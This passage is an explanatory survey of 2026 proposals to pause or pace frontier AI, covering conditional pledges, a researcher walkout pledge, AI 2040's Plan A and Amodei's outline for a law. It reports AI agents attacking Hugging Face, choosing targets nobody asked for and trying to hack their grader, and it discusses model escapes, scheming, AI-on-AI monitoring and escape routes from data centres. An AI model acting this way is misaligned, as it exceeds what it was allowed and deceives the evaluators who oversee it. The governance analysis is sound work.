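Anthropic's Amodei was more doubtful at the same meeting. He said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed down. Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* (2026) reports that he was thinking of geopolitical adversaries.

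Anthropic's June 2026 statement about pausing made verification an explicit condition. It did "expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" alongside its rivals, but only with systems that let developers check that others worldwide had really stopped and that prevented anyone from secretly using the slowdown to jump ahead. It also said that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called this an extremely complex form of arms control. OpenAI's position that month was that no single lab should set the pace and that democratic governments should make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

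Trazzi objected that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to anything. On 11 July, his group Stop the AI Race and a dozen others marched through San Francisco to demand that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put the crowd in the low hundreds. He joined because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it, and he thought Anthropic's statement was already close to it in spirit.

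After Amodei and Altman called for government intervention, the organisers planned a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

### A secret pledge by researchers

Staff could also make the promise themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, proposes that researchers pledge to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees sign at each of seven frontier companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A signer could take leave, walk out against company rules, or come to work but refuse all work except safety research. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to halt their work on mirror life, synthetic organisms that might cause a catastrophe.

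The first step would be a survey of the terms researchers might accept. A website would then collect signers' real names but publish only the number of signatures at each company, with the companies' names disguised. It would reveal the signers' names only once all seven companies reached the threshold.

Suppose N is 50 and K is 3, and the seven companies have 140, 95, 62, 51, 50, 48 and 3 signatures. Although 449 people have signed, nobody walks out, because two companies are below 50. If the pledge covered only the other five, 398 people would leave their work for three months. Even then, one signatory at the company with 50 signatures could cancel the walkout by withdrawing or changing jobs before it starts.

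Each extra company makes the condition harder to meet. If each had an independent 70% chance of reaching 50 signatures, all five would do so about 17% of the time, and all seven about 8%. The actual odds may be better, because an alarming incident would probably raise signature counts at every company at once. A percentage threshold might be fairer than a fixed one, since 50 people are 2.5% of a research staff of 2,000 but 25% of a staff of 200.

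While few people have signed, secrecy protects their careers in case the walkout never happens. But the website has to check that each signer works where they claim to, and the proposal's author concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. An employer might notice the verification email, and the list of names would be worth stealing.

The protection ends when the walkout begins. Companies could then dismiss the people on the list, although losing 50 researchers at once would hurt them more than losing one. Foreign staff face a greater risk. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, and some depend on H-1B work visas. If they lost their jobs, they would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Someone dismissed on the first day of a three-month walkout would reach that deadline a month before the walkout ended.

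Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek could face government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job. Leaving them out would make the threshold easier to reach, but Western researchers might then refuse to sign because Chinese companies would keep working. The proposal leaves open whether to include them.

It is also uncertain how much a walkout would slow anyone down. In the example, the minimum of 350 signers would be 7% of the roughly 5,000 researchers the MIRI draft counts at leading companies, so the effect depends on whether the signers include the few hundred people the draft considers critical. One commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on staff. The proposal's author replied that companies still need their researchers but that the period in which a walkout would matter may be ending. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research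 supports that concern.

The author sees some value in the pledge even if nobody ever walks out. A public count of people willing to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of concern than another open letter. If few signed, this would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that the industry won't restrain itself. But a low count would be ambiguous, because people who are concerned may not sign if they fear being fired or doubt the website's security.

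### Waiting for someone else to stop

These promises and demands differ most in what they leave out.

| Promise or demand | Who else must act | What stops | Who confirms it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | One safety-conscious project must come close to AGI first | OpenAI's competing work | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Other developers at or near the frontier must slow down or pause | Anthropic slows or pauses frontier development | Verification systems that someone has yet to build | Not stated |
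| The marchers' demand, July 2026 | Every other major lab in the world must pause | Frontier model development | Not stated | Not stated |
| Researchers' pledge, May 2026 | N employees at each of seven companies must sign | The signers' work on making AI more capable | The website checks employment, but nobody checks the walkout | After at least K months |

A conditional pledge removes the fear of stopping alone, which helps in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, sincere pledges can fail to produce a pause. If company A promises to stop once it has seen B stop, and B promises the same about A, both can keep their word and train indefinitely. Anthropic's statement has this problem because its condition is what others have verifiably done. The researchers' pledge avoids it by depending on how many companies have signed, not how many have stopped, so they would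 all stop together once enough had signed to reach the threshold. Companies could do the same by agreeing to pause at a set time after the last of them signs.

Someone must then check that the people who signed have stopped work. Fifty people at one company could sign and keep working while their rivals' staff left. Publishing the names would expose anyone who never left the office, but it would not show whether a person who stayed to do "safety research" was also improving the next model. Companies could reduce the risk of trusting each other by starting small. If company A idles its largest cluster for a week and lets company B's inspectors in, but B doesn't do the same, A loses a week rather than half a year.

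The other weakness is a condition that nobody can meet. A leader who expects at least one lab to refuse risks little by agreeing to pause if every lab in the world does, so Hassabis's "I think so" is weak evidence of what DeepMind would do if the others were ready to pause. A promise that depended on fewer rivals would mean more, but it would leave some developers free to catch up.

A short pause can work despite some holdouts, but a long one needs nearly everybody to join. After a three-month pause, a holdout that started five months behind would still be two months behind, but one that started two months behind would be a month ahead. The commenter on the researchers' proposal estimated that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need staff at xAI to join.

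A pledge can lead to a pause only if the companies that matter are few enough to list and each prefers a shared halt to a race. They must also agree on which work stops and when the pause starts and ends, and they need inspectors they all trust. Competition law may limit what they can agree among themselves. A government could help with the inspectors and the law. Fortune (2026) reported that the July 2026 letter from AI company employees asked for a way to hold every company to the same rules at once.

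## AI 2040: Plan A and its verified slowdown (July 2026)

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, whereas its previous scenario, AI 2027, was a forecast of a race that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A would let AI keep improving, but slowly and in public, while MIRI's treaty would hold general-purpose AI near its 2025 level until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

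### The deal and the shared ceiling

In the story, a US president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China has similar fears about AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Because the deal has to hold even if each side expects the other to cheat, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides inspect.

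*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the first year using the scenario and its supplements. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, governments account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Meanwhile, all new training stops. Data centres can keep running existing models, but inspectors install devices in the centres that would reveal any training.

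Training resumes in 2030 under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build and sell the models. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others can check what those companies do. By 2035 the best models match top human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising.

The plan doesn't rely on these expert-level AIs being trustworthy. Developers would keep them in data centres they couldn't escape, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades (about 25 years for a 10-terabyte model at 100,000 bits a second). Huge numbers of these AIs would work on alignment. If they succeed, regulators would gradually let AI go beyond the human level from 2040. If they don't, the pause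 could continue indefinitely, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project.

Life would still change very quickly during this slowdown. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The government supports everyone with a "citizen's dividend", funded by charging for permits to use computing power and robots.

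### 300,000 missing chips

Some chips would escape the search, partly because smugglers don't record their customers. Alexander reports that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that the scenario itself uses a slightly different figure, with each side confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. If the world had 20 million chips, which is close to Epoch AI's count of frontier chips, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips.

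That is enough for a large training run. At half their theoretical speed, 300,000 H100s in one place could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days. But the AI Futures Project most fears an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement. An explosion needs many experiments and many AI researchers running at once, all competing for the same chips. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson of Forethought, the group estimates that ten times as much computing power would make the explosion about five times as fast.

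The same rule gives a rough idea of how slow a secret programme would be. Suppose that half of the 20 million chips would otherwise go to AI research, as in the scenario, and that the explosion would take a year with those chips. A programme with 300,000 chips would have 33 times fewer, so the explosion would take about 12 times as long (5^(log₁₀ 33)), or about 12 years.

| Share of chips hidden | Number hidden | Chips in open research for each hidden chip | Time the secret programme needs |
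|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 100 | 25 years |
| 1% | 200,000 | 50 | 15 years |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 33 | 12 years |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 years |

This is much cruder than the group's own model, but that also gives an answer of more than a decade.

The table assumes that one programme holds all the missing chips. A government could more easily hide its own chips. Forethought puts the United States' share of computing power before the deal at 80% and China's at 8%. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so if each country hid 1.5% of its own, the United States would have 2.4 million hidden and China 240,000. By the rule above, the American programme would need about 14 years and the Chinese one nearly 70. On these figures, hidden American chips are a greater threat to China than hidden Chinese chips are to the United States.

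All these times hold only if computing power remains the main limit on progress. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader predicted that researchers would probably find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale. If a secret programme found methods ten times as efficient, and these sped up its work as much as having ten times as many chips would, the 12 years would fall to just over two.

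The programme must also be unable to buy new chips or steal an advanced model, since a stolen expert-level model would let it skip most of the work. Running for a decade would also put the programme at risk. One reader thought most AI chips break after about five years of use, and spies and informers would have many chances to expose the project.

### Publishing the research but not the models

Companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Outside researchers could then spot unsafe methods, and a company or a president would find it hard to give AIs a secret loyalty. Publication would also help companies in other countries catch up. Kokotajlo wants them to catch up because he fears a few chief executives, or one president, controlling the most capable AIs.

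It should also slow the search for better algorithms, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals will get for free. The AI Futures Project prefers progress to come from adding chips, because a government can't recall an algorithm the way it can switch off a data centre.

Critics doubt that publication would slow research much. The reader who expected an efficient algorithm pointed out that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave their discoveries away, as Google did with the transformer. Another commenter said that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's six authors, has since accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

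The first reader wanted secrecy instead, with security clearances for researchers, Chinese officials permanently inside American labs, and American officials permanently inside Chinese ones. In the best reply, a commenter asked what would happen once those labs found a very efficient algorithm. Both governments would know it and could run it in secret, so the deal would last only if both were too afraid to run it.

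Publication has a similar weakness, since a secret programme can also read the papers, including those on methods that regulators have banned. The plan's main protection is to keep frontier model weights private, so a secret programme would have to train its own models.

### Threatening each other's data centres

The plan deters cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working without regular coded messages from the rival country. If either country catches the other cheating, it can cut off the messages and destroy the other's centres. This is meant to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal, without killing anyone.

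The threat has to be credible because the plan allows so many more chips. Davidson estimates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, which is too fast for inspectors who need several days to confirm a breach.

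Davidson worries most that a country wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. The same fear would discourage China from destroying US data centres if the United States cheated, since China would lose its own in return. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild, and by then these would make up most of both economies. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. The plan gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power and China 20% by 2040, but the United States has ten times as many of the older chips that each country keeps in storage.

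The signal for retaliation is also less clear than in the nuclear case. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts. This point came up in the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on LessWrong. The essay's author added there that China might fear an unstable American president triggering the destruction for an unrelated reason.

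Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without waiting for human approval, which few governments would accept. He also suggests reversing the plan by banning new chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less computing power for a sudden race. If this approach proved unsafe, governments could switch to adding chips, whereas scrapping data centres they had already built would be very hard. However, getting more from fewer chips may require models that reason in ways people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which route is safer, but he would start with algorithms.

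### Why not simply stop?

The AI Futures Project also considers an indefinite shutdown, Plan S, and says it might be better than Plan A. Its main objection is that a shutdown wouldn't last. Alexander points to the START nuclear treaties, which held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. If a treaty collapses after a decade without AI progress, the race resumes, and researchers will have had no better models to study in the meantime.

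Delay would also give a secret programme more time to succeed, and chips and algorithms could improve until a university could train a dangerous model. Alexander adds that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and that the risk of these accumulates during a delay. This reason is not in the plan's main text.

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Possibly decades, with no end date | About ten years, with training paused in the first year and progress paused again from 2035 |
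| Permitted progress | Existing models, small training runs and some specialised systems | General-purpose AI up to the level of top human experts |
| Research into better algorithms | Banned or supervised | Public, with bans on methods that regulators consider dangerous |
| Exit | A mature science of alignment, plus agreement between the United States and China | Confidence that expert-level AIs are aligned, after which regulators gradually loosen the limits |

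A reader who favoured a shutdown returned to the idea of destroying chips and factories, and thought rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new treaty if the first one failed. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret programme would be more dangerous under a shutdown. With 100,000 chips, it would fall far behind the legal projects in Plan A, but in a shutdown there would be no legal projects ahead of it. The reader thought that spies would probably find the programme, and that even if they didn't, its AI would have no robot economy or giant data centres to take over.

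Nate Soares of MIRI prefers a shutdown for a different reason. He expects people who study alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, though he called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). He still thinks the attempt could be worthwhile if it produced evidence that persuaded leaders to shut down AI development. Kokotajlo, however, told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers working alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years.

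Supporters of a shutdown also have to say what people would do with the extra time. One supporter suggested making humans more intelligent, so that wiser people could decide what to build. A Plan A author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 30 or 40 years, longer than he expected a treaty to last.

The choice between Plan A and a shutdown depends mainly on how long a treaty can last and whether expert-level AIs can do honest safety research. If a treaty is likely to fail within ten years, Plan A would leave the world with more safety research than a shutdown would, but also with thousands of times more computing power for the race that followed. The danger from the extra computing power could outweigh the benefit of the extra research unless the threat to destroy data centres works.

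### Terms both governments could accept

The deal would be hard to negotiate because, although attractive to China, it would require an American president to give up much of the country's lead. The United States has ten times as much computing power as China before the deal and less than twice as much by 2040. American companies would also have to publish their algorithms. Forethought warns that if the deal later collapsed, China's industrial strength could help it win the race.

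Less generous terms might lead China to reject the deal instead. Mowshowitz reports that one critic thinks China would accept equality but never a treaty that locked in American superiority, while another thinks Washington would insist on staying ahead. He concedes that there may be no terms both would accept, but replies that when both sides stand to gain a great deal, agreements often look impossible until shortly before governments sign them.

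China may also see no need for a deal. The LessWrong essay puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually does. His argument works if the weaker side can offer something the stronger side wants. An American government that expected to win the AI race would sign a deal only if it feared the consequences of winning.

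The essay's main objection is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that covers both countries. International agreements normally replace some of this bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Rules matter more here because each country could destroy much of the other's economy. But a procedure that suits the United States may not suit China, and neither would want smaller countries to have the deciding vote.

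Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even an unstructured deal, with public research and a credible threat, would be better than the current situation. He may be right, but that doesn't explain why two rivals would sign before knowing how they would settle disputes.

The same essay warns that governments could read almost anything people ask an AI, because inspectors would have physical access to the computers. The plan would guarantee that companies keep no record of customers' requests, but on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Up to 100 billion could run without this guarantee. Kokotajlo said Plan A would still work with much more privacy, and that surveillance would be worse in the alternatives he opposes, where fewer companies control the best AI. A government could still remove the privacy rules later.

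### Officials who explain the evidence away

Inspectors can count chips, but someone also has to decide whether a new training method is dangerous. A commenter on the announcement described a hypothetical case in which an Indian company publishes a paper on making its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the method also makes the model smarter. The American safety institute has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme. The president would then have to threaten other countries over an ambiguous test score while also running the rest of the government.

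No one in this story hides anything, but each official has a reason to treat the evidence as inconclusive, and in the meantime companies come to depend on the method. The commenter expected such a system to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and was more confident that governments could control chips and factories.

"AI 2040: Plan A" relies on publication to bring in outside critics, and it includes a version of the story in which regulators approve a flawed safety case. The AI Futures Project also hopes that trustworthy AI advisers will improve public debate, but a president can dismiss their warnings too. MIRI's limits leave less room to dismiss a warning, because a developer has either passed 10^24 operations or it hasn't. The AI Futures Project accepts that a shutdown is simpler and that inexpert regulators would find it harder to get wrong.

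### If superintelligence is far away

Many critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start, and the writer Ramez Naam argued that returns on AI research diminish too steeply for an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz agrees that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050, because countries would have accepted surveillance and lost growth for nothing, but he thinks it is coming much sooner. AI is doing a growing share of the research at Anthropic, which supports his view but doesn't prove that progress will accelerate without limit.

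The economic forecasts are easier to separate from the plan. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that any realistic economy could grow by 50% in a year. If he is right, the dividend would be far smaller, but governments would still have the same reasons to inspect data centres.

Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure which side is right, suggested that both sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could accept because they don't expect the events to happen. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to the agreement, since people have already ignored several warning signs that they once called red lines.

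### The authors' own odds

The AI Futures Project thinks Plan A, its recommendation, probably won't happen. Five of the six authors estimated its likelihood in a supplement that compares the plans, and Hamamoto, who checked the supplement in October 2026, reports a range of 3–15%. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", from an interview in late July. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

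| What the United States does | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees a verified slowdown (Plan A) | 3–15% | 72% |
| Sabotages China's AI projects to gain time | 8–15% | 50% |
| Slows its own companies by law | 8–25% | 45% |
| Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

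The last column gives the median estimates of Eli Lifland, who wrote the supplement. He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A beats the other four. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15% and expects that in practice the world won't solve the problems in time.

### A timetable that events may overtake

In the story, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 without a deal, so a president who acts in 2029 is just in time. Kokotajlo now expects this sooner. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had improved faster than it expected, and by July Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of full automation by the end of 2028. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier in August, and Kokotajlo repeated his estimate to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, as Hamamoto reports.

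If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, a deal in 2029 could come too late. In the scenario's version of an unrestrained race, AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top experts within a year. Plan A would pause at roughly that level in 2035, so the countries might have no room left to advance AI safely together and would have to begin with the final pause. The estimate for hidden chips would also be less reassuring, because a secret programme could start with a copy of an expert-level model.

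In August the group suggested changing the order of its plan so that the United States would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. One option is to make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can see. Another is to let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. These rules would be quicker to introduce than a treaty, but the United States would have to adopt them without knowing whether China would follow.

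### What Plan A needs

The devices for monitoring data centres don't exist yet in a form that rivals would trust. Alexander says they would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. If governments began in December 2026, the devices would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028, possibly after the AI they were meant to restrain had been built. A deal before then would rely on the cruder first-year measures, such as public declarations, visiting inspectors and a ban on all training.

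Plan A, like the off switch, works only if chips stay traceable and remain the main source of progress. Both governments must also fear an uncontrolled race more than they value winning it, and must keep fearing it through several changes of leader. Otherwise, neither would destroy a cheating rival's data centres if that meant losing its own. Finally, the locked data centres must for several years contain AIs that are as capable as the best human hackers, while those AIs help researchers learn how to trust them.

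## AI companies ask for a government-backed slowdown (July to December 2026)

In *AI 2040* a US president proposes the slowdown, but in 2026 the request came first from people building frontier AI, more than a thousand of whom wrote to the US government in July. The heads of four leading companies endorsed slower progress in September, and in November Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law to enforce it.

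### From testing models to slowing them down

In June, Amodei was still asking for something milder. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. This went well beyond the disclosure laws Anthropic had supported in 2025, but it would not have limited how fast companies could train new models.

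By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well. One of the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. In November, METR added to the evidence for this when it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

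The other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During a cybersecurity test in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack the platform. Amodei wrote that they chose targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

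That forecast is Amodei's own, and a single incident can't confirm it. But he warned other companies not to treat the break-in as only OpenAI's problem, since similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Outsiders also learned of the problem late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the company's partial disclosure to the end of July.

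Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he wrote, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. After the 2023 letter, supporters of conditional pauses had made a similar argument for delaying a pause. But they also wanted it to begin well before the danger arrived, and Amodei estimated that little of that time was left.

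### What the employees asked for

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It gives automated research as the reason and doesn't mention the break-in. The signatories warn that AI's capabilities could soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

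The letter has 1,171 signatories according to its website, slightly fewer than the 1,200 in news reports. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The website doesn't give the share of the companies' staff who signed. The MIRI draft estimated that leading companies had around 5,000 researchers in 2025, and 1,171 would be 23% of that. The share of all staff must be lower, because the companies also employ many people who don't do research.

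The signatories are asking only for the ability to slow down. The government could fully grant this request by paying for research into verification, without any company having to delay training its next model. As with the off switch, people can therefore support creating this ability even if they disagree about whether anyone should use it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would make more people aware of a "possible need" for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing in his comment that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

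Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved. The letter doesn't say what would justify a slowdown or how long one should last, so its signatories may have very different policies in mind. Altman and other leaders soon said they supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

### Nine hours in September

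Amodei published his September essay on the morning of the 12th. The heads of three rival companies endorsed it within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

| Leader | What he endorsed | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Evaluators inside every company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments | How much slower progress should be |
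| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Amodei's view in general ("Dario is right") | Any action by his own company |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier", and evaluators inside OpenAI | How long a slowdown should last and who would enforce it |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay | The details, which he said "need working through", and any commitment by DeepMind |

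Hassabis had said in January that he would probably advocate a pause if every other big company agreed. His support in September didn't depend on the other companies, but it was for something much vaguer. Musk's endorsement was a surprise because, although he had signed the 2023 open letter, he had not joined more recent industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

Amodei made one commitment that did not depend on his rivals' actions. Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. They would report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Some countries already place government supervisors in banks' offices in a similar way. Anthropic had said in June that any pause would depend on proof that others had stopped, and evaluators inside each company could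 help provide that proof.

Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Days later, he said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping, according to *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that he accepted the shift towards safety would have drawbacks. One was a delayed stock market listing. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

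### Amodei's outline for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it ever ceased to believe that powerful AI could be built safely.

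Instead he wants a law requiring companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the models. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) lists the dangers they would test for: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to national security. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had done voluntarily.

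The government could block a model's release, its use inside the company or its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In June Amodei had asked only that the government be able to block releases. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, and could block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

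Like any training licence, it would require the agency to rely on forecasts of a model's capabilities, or to test unfinished versions and stop training partway through.

Amodei had suggested in September that a law might instead limit the computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. The AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects thresholds to lead to disputed judgements because the science of assessing AI risk is so poor. Under a compute limit, regulators would not have to judge whether a model is safe, but they would have to decide which work makes AI more capable, and Westover and Sheffield found no clean definition of such work.

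Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points but criticizes the company's overall strategy.

OpenAI published its own essay the same day. According to Parekh, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want companies to share limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's, and to raise them only as safeguards are shown to work. This resembles Plan A's shared ceiling, but without the inspectors or the threats. In June OpenAI had said that democratic governments should make the rules, but the new essay gives governments no role and proposes no means of enforcement. OpenAI also disclosed in the essay that it paused the training of its most capable models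 in September.

### A wait before AI improves AI

The most unusual part of Amodei's outline is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Suppose a company finishes training model B on 1 March, and B is much better than its predecessor, A. Under a 60-day wait, the company could test B and improve its safeguards, but its engineers would have to keep using A to develop model C until 30 April. The company could still sell B during the wait, but a regulator would then also have to stop rivals from buying access to B and using it in their own research.

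Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time the wait would gain. Lifland estimated the delay to the automation of AI research and of white-collar work, while *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

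| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These figures are very uncertain, and they come from the same model, so they don't confirm one another. Lifland also generously assumes that companies start waiting in January 2027 and wait after every small improvement.

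The delays are short because research doesn't stop during the wait. As Gould and Bostock explain, engineers continue with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If research stopped completely during each wait and superintelligence were six generations away, 60-day waits would delay it by 360 days instead of 126.

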